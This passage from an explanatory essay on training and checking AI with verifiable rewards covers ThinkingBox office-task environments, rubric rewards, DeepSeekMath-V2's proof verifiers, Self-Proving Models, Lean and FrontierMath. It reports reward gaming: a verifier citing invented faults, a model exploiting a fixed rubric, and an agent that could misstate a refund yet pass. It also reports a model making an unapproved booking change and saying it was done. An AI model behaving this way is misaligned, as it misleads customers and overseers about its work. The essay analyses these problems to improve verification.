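Each c is 1 if a check passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0. An agent that refunds the right order but also changes another customer's record gets a reward of 0. The agent may use any sequence of actions to reach the right final state, but it can't see the expected state. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a version of ThinkingBox that other developers can use for training, which also has a pass-or-fail reward. This version reports software breakdowns separately, so they don't count as failures by the agent.

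For their main training run, Li and colleagues used GRPO on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Before training, they had the model try a larger pool of tasks and kept 187 that it seemed likely to pass between about 8% and 90% of the time. None of these were among the 507 test tasks. During training, they replaced any group in which all eight attempts earned the same reward. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a method that takes less computing, adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original model fixed.

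The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed, averaged over 20 attempts at each test task.

| Kind of work | 27B before | 27B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.03 | 67.91 | 19.90 | 41.89 |
| Car insurance | 47.85 | 56.45 | 0.70 | 4.70 |
| Hotel booking | 53.41 | 62.69 | 4.71 | 15.38 |
| Bank IT support | 47.88 | 62.40 | 1.15 | 2.36 |
| Consultancy support | 45.69 | 54.51 | 2.33 | 3.37 |
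| All tasks | 51.70 | 60.78 | 5.65 | 13.33 |

The larger model improved in all five kinds of work. Its new average was slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%, although the reported error ranges overlap, and below Claude Opus 5's 66.50%. The smaller model's results are what one would expect from group scoring. It gained 22 points in retail, where it had already passed a fifth of its attempts, and about one point in the two kinds of support work, where it had almost never passed.

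An average can hide unreliable behaviour on a single task. Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, describe a traveller who asks to swap a suite for a cheaper room on a $1,450 booking, a change that company policy says a manager must approve first. Before training, the 27-billion-parameter model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller that it was done. After 50 training steps, it left the booking and the payments alone in all 20. They also report that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. Li and colleagues give a higher starting figure of 10.93%, or about 55 tasks, so the true improvement may be smaller. Even after training, the model failed at least once on about four tasks in five.

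This is good evidence that checks can spread beyond mathematics and code. The tasks resemble paid work, and the agent has to find information and follow rules as well as reason. However, the test used the same kind of verdict as the training, so it can't show improvement in anything the verdict doesn't cover. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's final message. An agent could refund the correct amount, tell the customer a different one, and pass. In the other 30 tasks, a model also checks the message, for instance to judge whether the agent disclosed confidential information.

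ThinkingBox also depends on people deciding in advance what the correct final state is. Reviewers inspected every task and removed or revised any in which company policy supported conflicting outcomes. At a real support desk, someone has to resolve those cases.

### Scoring open-ended work with rubrics

A letter to a customer has no single correct final state, but people can often list what a good one should contain. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how researchers first used such rubrics to evaluate models and later turned them into training rewards. A simple rubric reward is the weight of the criteria satisfied divided by the total weight:

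R = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if a judging model finds it satisfied and 0 if not. For a negative criterion, which describes a fault, one option is to set mᵢ to 1 when the fault is absent.

Suppose a model writes the covering letter for the furniture invoice. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the correct total, 3 for explaining the discount and 2 for giving the payment date. It also has a negative criterion, which gives 2 points if the letter avoids promising a discount the supplier doesn't offer. The letter states the total and the date and makes no false promise, but it doesn't explain the discount. It earns 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 of 12 possible points, so the reward is 0.75.

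The choice of formula affects what the model learns. This one gives a blank page 2/12 because the page contains no false promise. A developer could instead subtract points for faults and divide by the 10 positive points, which would give the blank page 0 and the letter 7/10. The first formula still gives 7/12 to a letter whose only error is the wrong total, while ThinkingBox would give an agent nothing for a comparable error. Partial credit helps a model improve, but the average reward can rise while some totals are still wrong.

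Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tried to get a usable rubric from a small amount of expert time. They wanted to train a model to reword questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewordings and explained their grades. The researchers turned those explanations into four weighted criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2 by a judging model, and compared its scores with expert grades they had held back. They used the rubric for training only after this comparison, and combined it with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

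The graded reward gave the model something to learn from in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. This improved search quality modestly, by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. The work was motivated by finance, but the experiments used a public collection of general questions and a small model. They support the claim that experts can write down some of their judgement once and have a model apply it thousands of times. They don't show whether the judging model would apply it correctly to pension rules.

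In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used no experts during training. They started from the idea that a model may be better at recognising a good story than at writing one. When a small model compared several of its own stories in pairs and chose the best, an outside judging model preferred its choices to stories it had written in a single try. They then trained the small model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. A fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred steps because the model learned to exploit it, so they introduced new criteria one at a time and gave the newest half the weight.

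Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The same method raised scores by 14.6% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with rubrics. This suggests that a useful reward doesn't always require a judge stronger than the model in training. But improvement over an earlier version is a weak standard for medical advice, because the better of two answers may still be wrong.

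### Teaching a model to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed example of building a check where an answer key is not enough. The researchers wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A proof often has no final number to compare with a key, and models trained on final answers still wrote invalid proofs and accepted flawed ones. The researchers therefore trained a model to judge proofs as a mathematician would, instead of translating everything into Lean.

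The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that called for proofs and had an earlier model write candidate solutions. Mathematicians graded a sample of the solutions: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and grade it. If the verifier used the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its grade and s the mathematician's. For a proof with a fatal flaw, a grade of 0.5 therefore earned a reward of 0.5, and a grade of 1 earned nothing.

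Under this reward, the verifier could still earn full marks if it gave a flawed proof the right grade for an invented reason. The mathematicians therefore also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with invented faults no longer earned full marks.

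The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier's scores had been part of the reward, so the increase shows that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. By itself, it's weak evidence that a mathematician would find the analyses that much better.

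Next came the model that writes proofs. At first, when asked to check its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by making it write an assessment after each proof and rewarding both parts. If the format is correct, the reward is:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · q

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the model gives itself, and q is the meta-verification score for its assessment. The table gives the reward in five cases, assuming q is 1 when the assessment is accurate.

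| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims it is perfect | 0 |
| 0 | Accurately explains why it fails | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Accurately lists the minor errors | 0.62 |
| 1 | Calls it worthless | 0.76 |
| 1 | Recognises it as perfect | 1 |

A model that can't solve a problem earns more reward if it admits this, and more still if it uses its own criticism to repair the proof before submitting it. The reward weights discourage the model from settling for admission, since an honest failure earns less than a quarter of what a success does. But all these rewards depend on the verifier's grade. If the verifier mistakenly gives a false proof a 1 and the model also rates it as perfect, the proof and the self-assessment can together earn the full reward.

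The verifier therefore has to improve along with the prover. As proofs improved, their errors became subtler and mathematicians took longer to grade them. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each proof. When an analysis reported a fault, a majority of several meta-verification rounds had to confirm it. A proof received the lowest grade from these analyses if enough confirmed analyses gave that grade. It received a 1 if no run found a confirmed fault, and unclear cases went to mathematicians or were discarded. This process replaced all human grading in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its grades agreed well with those of experts in quality checks.

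Automatic grading makes the method much easier to extend, but it risks shared blind spots. If the verifier misses a fault in every run, the grade is 1, and the next verifier is then trained on that grade. More runs help only with the kinds of fault that the verifier catches at least occasionally. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) quotes a Qwen team paper that also concludes, from work on coding agents, that verification must develop along with the model it checks.

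On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the finished model solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so these results are stronger evidence than the paper's comparisons on easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading.

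Those scores came only partly from training. For each hard problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, for a total of 4,096 analyses. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The competition results therefore show what the trained model can do with a great deal of checking at the time of use, which few office tasks would justify.

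DeepSeek started with human grades and ended with a verifier good enough to train on without them. This result is important to the argument that checks will spread, because a legal or medical verifier could start the same way. It would be harder to build, because a proof contains nearly everything needed to judge it and mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. A lawyer checking a memo has to look up the cases it cites and may disagree with colleagues about how they apply.

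The method also differs in aim from that of Kirchner and colleagues, whose weak verifier stood in for human readers. DeepSeek's final model both writes and checks the proofs. This can make proofs more reliable, but it does not train the model to write for a weaker reader.

### The reported "universal verifier"

Supporters sometimes point to press reports that OpenAI already has a general version of such a grader. Before GPT-5's release, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, especially on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of a model's outputs. Palazzolo and Woo reported in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5* that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help overcome a slowdown in AI progress.

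If the report is right, OpenAI had a way to reward work that has no answer key. But "universal" describes the range of outputs the grader can score, and it could still score many of them wrongly. Judging its importance would require knowing its false acceptance rate in each field. Dubois's interview makes the general idea plausible, since he says a large part of his team works on having models judge other models. He doesn't confirm that a universal verifier exists or that OpenAI used one for GPT-5.

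This evidence also doesn't show that laboratories have adopted adversarial prover-verifier training, in which a prover is rewarded for deceiving the verifier. DeepSeek never rewarded its prover for passing off a wrong proof as right. Dubois doesn't mention such training in The Transcript Desk's transcript, and NVIDIA, in describing Nemotron 3 Super, mentions only verifiers that score attempts.

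## The case for checking each answer when it is used

Training on checked results raises the share of a model's answers that are right, but an accounts clerk with one invoice to pay needs to know whether that one total is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that accuracy is normally an average over many inputs and guarantees nothing about any particular one. They propose that a model should prove each answer to a checking program before anyone relies on it.

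How convincing an answer looks is a poor substitute for checking it. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians called First Proof set AI systems ten problems. According to The Sociable, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. Newer models are better at mathematics, but their mistakes may be no easier to find. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the group, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the group learned from the first round how difficult checking can be.

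### A model that has to prove its answer

Amit and colleagues call their systems Self-Proving Models. Somebody fixes a verifier in advance, normally an ordinary program. The model answers a question, the verifier asks it a series of further questions about that answer, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. Lecture slides from MIT describe the guarantee with two numbers:

- δ, the soundness error, is the highest chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, whichever prover is arguing for it.
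- ε is the model's own failure rate. On questions drawn from a given distribution, the model convinces the verifier at least 1 − ε of the time.

The verifier accepts at least 1 − ε of the model's answers, and at most δ of the answers can be both wrong and accepted, so the model is right at least 1 − δ − ε of the time.

Only ε is an average. If an office begins to receive invoices unlike those the model trained on, the model may fail many more checks, so ε rises, but δ stays the same because it doesn't depend on the model or the mix of questions. The office sees more rejections, which it can handle, and no more wrong totals get through than δ allows.

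Amit and colleagues tried this on a small problem. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove that it was right. Take 252 and 198, whose greatest common divisor is 18. Dividing shows that 18 goes into both (14 times and 11 times), but 9 goes into both as well, so division alone can't show that 18 is the greatest. The classical way to finish the proof is to supply two more whole numbers, here 4 and −5:

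4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. If a model answers 9, it would need two whole numbers that make the left-hand side equal 9. The left-hand side is always a multiple of 18, so no such numbers exist and no prover, however capable, can find them. Therefore, δ is zero for this check.

The best trained model proved its answer about 96% of the time, according to PaperNotes' third-party summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. If δ were zero, a user would get a certified correct answer in those cases and a visible failure in the rest.

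The example works because number theory supplies a short certificate that is easy to check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* points out that Self-Proving Models rely on verifiers built by hand. Much office work has no such verifier, and sometimes building one would be of little use. For example, a program that could check the furniture invoice's total from scratch could replace the model.

### What Lean guarantees

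Lean avoids part of this problem because one checker covers every claim that can be stated in its language, no matter who wrote the proof or how. A person or a model can mark an unfinished step with "sorry", and Lean accepts the rest of the file with a warning. When OpenAI published ten new results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry", so no step was missing.

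That count doesn't show whether the theorem means what a reader thinks it means. In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction stops at zero, so 30 − 50 equals 0. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a customer overdraw. A programmer stores balances as natural numbers and states the theorem "balance minus withdrawal is never below zero". Lean accepts a one-line proof, because no natural number is below zero. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the software stops a customer with £30 from withdrawing £50.

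People therefore still have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. On the Lean project's public leaderboard, for example, reviewers look carefully at each new problem before accepting it, while a program verifies the solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says he believes claims that Lean has verified but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Relying on a proof without studying it is a real loss for mathematicians, though a clerk who only wants the right total can probably accept this.

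### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians a very large test of this approach by publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

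Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Lean is good at catching sign errors like this one. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

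Outside confirmation has come slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, thought seven of them relevant, and found that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results without Lean proofs. These expectations are informed, but they can't establish whether a particular theorem is correct.

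Many of the texts are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. When a result has a Lean proof, bad writing keeps readers from understanding why it is true, but without a Lean proof they may have no practical way to find out whether it is true.

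OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, so the theorem probably holds. But anyone who trusted the paper's argument because of the Lean proof was relying on a check of a different argument.

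A reader can also underestimate what a proof establishes. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a New Scientist report of 4 December, describes how outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's AI-generated proofs solved a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set. This proof may or may not be one of the 722. The problem concerns how large a logic circuit must be to do certain computations. Formal checking can establish that a proof's steps hold, but in this case people who knew the subject had to recognize what those steps proved.

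### Formal checks as a product

Businesses would like certificates of this kind for their own work. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech business newspaper e15, describes the commercial hope for an AI system that can guarantee that a chip, or the software in an aircraft or a power station, will behave as specified. These cases are promising because engineers can often write down precisely what the product must do.

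Company policies are messier. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against rules taken from a company's own documents. For the furniture supplier, any check of this general kind would start with a person or a model turning the contract into a rule, such as "the discount is 10% if the goods come to more than £1,000, and otherwise nothing". Suppose a customer then asks about an order for exactly £1,000, and the chatbot promises 10% off. Software translates the promise into the terms of the rule (goods = 1,000, discount = 10%), and a logic program finds that the promise conflicts with the rule.

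The last step is exact, but both translations can go wrong. A model might read "more than" as "at least", or miss that the chatbot hedged its promise. An accuracy figure for a product like this is useful only if it covers the translations as well as the logic. Who measured it also matters, because a seller can choose test documents with unusually clear rules.

### A person as the verifier

Most users don't read formal logic, but many could compare two calendar entries. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, analyzes when a person with limited time can act as the verifier.

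The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each pass adds to a running score, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is again the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. The organiser also rejects the schedule if time runs out before then.

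The score starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄, where

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the organiser carries out correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the organiser carries it out correctly. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, a random draw misses the conflict 99 times in 100, so q is 0.99. If c is 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and each pass raises the score by less than 1%. To keep false acceptances below 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes 332 passed checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

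Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error. The paper's other example is checking a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices). A known test multiplies the tables by a random string of zeros and ones, and it catches a wrong product at least half the time. With the paper's assumed rates of human error, the chance of accepting a wrong product after five such tests is at most about 3.3%. Redoing the whole multiplication by hand is exact in principle, but people make mistakes in long calculations, so the limit is 6.2%. A correct product has slightly more chances to fail under the five tests, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance is 91%, compared with 94% when the multiplication is redone.

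These guarantees depend on five conditions, and real users are likely to meet some of them more often than others.

| Condition | Can a real user meet it? |
|---|---|
| The claim is definitely true or false, and stays fixed during the review | Yes for a schedule or an invoice; no for matters of taste or contested judgement |
| A false claim has a known chance of failing each check, whatever the model replies | Yes with a complete list of requirements or a mathematical test; seldom in free conversation |
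| The person carries out the check correctly at a known minimum rate, even if the model presents the evidence confusingly | Unknown; the authors tested no people |
| The model gives adequate replies when its claim is true | Only measurement can show this; if it fails, users reject good answers |
| Enough checks fit into the time available | Yes for the tables of numbers, on the authors' assumptions; no for the long schedule |

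It is unclear whether people carry out small checks reliably, and the early evidence isn't encouraging. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2020), each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The paper reports simulations in which a second language model asked the questions in place of a person. It could challenge anything in an answer but ran none of the prescribed checks, so the guarantees didn't apply. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong first answers from the company's larger Sonnet 4.6, and 67% of the right ones. On a harder exam it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair of models did better on that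 exam, but the verifier still accepted 37% of the wrong answers.

### The reply: few questions fit, and every check takes time

Sceptics can point out that most of what people ask can't be stated formally. Nobody can write a theorem that is true exactly when a legal memo gives good advice. It is possible to check a quotation against its source, but that won't reveal errors in the source. Even in mathematics, the subject best suited to Lean, OpenAI published more than half of its main results without a Lean proof.

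Checking also takes time, and unlike training, it has to be repeated for every answer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. DeepSeekMath-V2 began each hard problem with thousands of analyses of its own proofs. A clerk who has to question a model five times about each invoice may soon stop checking.

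The objection about time seems the weaker of the two. It applies when people or large models do the checking, but a program can run the greatest-common-divisor check almost instantly, and the main expense is writing it once. A company that asks the same kind of question thousands of times can recover that expense. The shortage of formal statements is harder to overcome. Models may get better at translating contracts into logic, but someone still has to confirm that the translation matches what the parties meant. Checks at the time of use therefore look most promising for repetitive work where the rules are clear and mistakes have serious consequences, and much less promising for a one-off memo.

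### Using the same check in training

A check at the time of use sorts a model's answers but does not improve them. If a model can prove 600 of 1,000 answers, people have to deal with the other 400, and training that raises the number proved to 960 leaves them only 40. Users benefit from both training and checking because training reduces ε and the check keeps δ low.

The later version of *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit and colleagues, 2025) combines verified-output training with checking each answer when it is used. It describes two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with the verifier and learns from its verdicts. After training, the same verifier questions the model about every answer.

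A verifier can also check an answer while a model is still writing it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) analyses a learned verifier that judges a chain of thought one step at a time. The models producing the steps can be weak, as long as at least one of them always has some minimum chance of continuing a correct argument correctly. If that chance is 20%, twenty independent attempts will all fail only about 1% of the time, so models that would rarely produce a correct solution alone can build one with the help of a reliable verifier. The result holds even if the models change their behaviour in response to earlier verdicts. But the verifier has to learn from steps that another source has already marked as right or wrong, so this approach needs ground truth too.

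How safely a developer can use the same check in training and on each answer when it is used depends on the check's soundness. A developer can train a model against the greatest-common-divisor verifier for as long as they like, because no wrong answer has a certificate for the model to find. Training against a judging model is not safe in this way, because some wrong answers can get its approval.

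## Whether success on checkable problems carries over to ordinary work

Verified-output training works best where answers are easy to check, and in most paid work they aren't. A developer who wants to sell a bookkeeping assistant can hope that skill learned on mathematics and code will carry over, or can build checks for bookkeeping. Sceptics doubt both that the skill carries over very far and that anyone can build checks for enough kinds of work to make up the difference.

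### What the sceptics say

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that models did far better on hard tests than their economic effect would suggest. He gave the example of someone who asks a model to fix a coding bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the person asks it to fix the second, it apologises again and brings back the first.

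Sutskever offered two explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The second is that people have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, whereas pretraining uses all the available text. Researchers who want good scores on release day may choose tasks that resemble the tests, perhaps without meaning to. If the models also do badly on tasks unlike those they trained on, they will score well but disappoint in use.

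Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever could only say that some people have "it". The second student evidently had more talent to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that the first student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm or taught nothing useful elsewhere.

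In *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy called reinforcement learning terrible, though he thinks everything else is much worse. The Decoder reports that he considers the rewards for tasks such as problem solving unreliable and easy to manipulate, and that he would like models to learn in interactive environments from the consequences of their own actions.

In April 2026, Karpathy gave two reasons why models had improved so dramatically at programming (quoted in Willison, 2026). Tests can show whether a program works, while writing is much harder to judge. Businesses also pay more for programming, so the laboratories put most of their people on it. If writing lags because it is hard to check, more staff won't help much. But if a field lags because it has received less attention, as Dubois argues for law and medicine, it should catch up once a laboratory starts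 working on it.

### Adding more kinds of task

Patel suggested to Sutskever that if winning coding competitions doesn't teach a model to improve a real codebase, developers should add training tasks that do. He also mentioned the more ambitious option of finding a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and get better at something else.

Sutskever later clarified, according to The Decoder, that current methods will keep delivering improvements, although "something important" will still be missing. The two sides disagree about how much a developer gains from each new environment. If practice at bookkeeping improves only bookkeeping, somebody has to build an environment for every trade and rebuild it whenever the rules change. A few dozen environments might cover most office work if that practice also improves the handling of insurance claims.

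The ThinkingBox results fit either view, because the larger model got better at new tasks in all five kinds of simulated office work, but nobody tested it on any other kind of work.

### How far mathematics has gone

Mathematics is the supporters' best evidence, because models have improved at it much faster than most experts expected. After models had mastered the older tests of grade-school and competition problems, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, worked with more than 60 mathematicians to create FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems. When it released the test in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to remain beyond the models' abilities for several years, according to henry's (2026) article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath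 Tier 4*.

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Most of the contributors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent a few weeks on a small research project in their own field and then condensed the result into one question that a program could mark. Epoch suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. It declared Tier 4 saturated fourteen months after adding it.

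| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The second and third scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and henry reports the others. "Saturated" here means that every problem has been solved at least once, by any model. Astra solved the last remaining problem.

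The rise from 38% to 83% probably reflects corrections to the test as well as better models. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected, and Epoch AI then had two models flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. A correct solution gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so the errors in the original set probably lowered scores.

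OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to some of the problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on those problems with its results on the rest. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% and 42%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show whether the model had an advantage.

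A model can reach a right answer through poor mathematics. When Tier 4 was launched, models had solved three of its problems between them by relying on true assumptions they hadn't properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, says that models used to look for numerical shortcuts in it. He found Astra's solution close to his own, and that similarity is better evidence of mathematical ability than the score.

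Mathematicians have also begun to use these models in their own research, where no answer key exists. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Authors may have become more willing to disclose it, but a sixfold rise in four months probably reflects real use. So skill at checkable problems seems to carry over to unchecked work in the same subject.

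Unsolved research problems remain much harder, even with a perfect check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open conjectures from the collection named after mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean on a budget of $300. Astra resolved two of the conjectures.

### What a mathematics problem has that a disputed bill lacks

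A FrontierMath problem is fully stated, has one right answer and takes almost no effort to check. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and the answer is scored automatically.

Suppose the office that bought the chairs and desks asks an assistant to sort out a dispute with the supplier, without saying whether the problem is the price, a late delivery or a scratched desk. The assistant first has to find out. It could then reasonably ask for a refund, a replacement or a discount on the next order. The office won't know whether the assistant chose well until the supplier replies, and perhaps not until it next needs a favour from the supplier. A developer who simulated the dispute for training would have to settle all this beforehand, as ThinkingBox does for its tasks.

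People who design mathematics tests look for problems without these complications. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its collection of unsolved problems includes only those whose solutions a computer can verify, because otherwise people would have to read every AI-written proof. That rule is sensible for a test, but the scores then measure performance on the part of mathematics best suited to automatic checking.

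Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the usual kind of reasoning test obsolete because the best models can now do nearly all text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert several hours. A useful new test has to be longer, harder to grade, not purely text, or beyond what human experts can do. Tests are therefore likely to become more like ordinary work and more expensive to run.

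### The best mathematician is not the best programmer

A model can lead in mathematics without leading in software engineering, which suggests that mathematical skill does not carry over freely to other fields. Epoch combines many test results into an index and also calculates it separately for mathematics and for software engineering. In September 2026 Astra had the highest mathematics score ever recorded, 170, but its software score of 164 was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. That three-point gap is meaningful, since Astra's overall score was only four points above that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models have mostly done better in software than in mathematics.

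Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate index. Astra and Sol both scored 61, five points behind Fable 5.1, even though Astra had improved on Sol's Tier 4 score by nearly 15 points.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training on mathematics, because the companies that built the models also differ in many other choices. Astra does lead Epoch's overall index, at 166. The results make complete transfer unlikely, but they are consistent with substantial transfer.

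Other tests measure whether a model can learn something unfamiliar, which is closer to Sutskever's complaint. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in a small game without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. In the second set-up, it also used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. These results are strong evidence against the view that models can't cope with new problems. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's caution that these closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-endedness of the real world. Each game also has a clear way to win. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published two months before Astra's release, reports that models struggled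 to improve with experience at a complex board game.

### When maintainers review code that passed the tests

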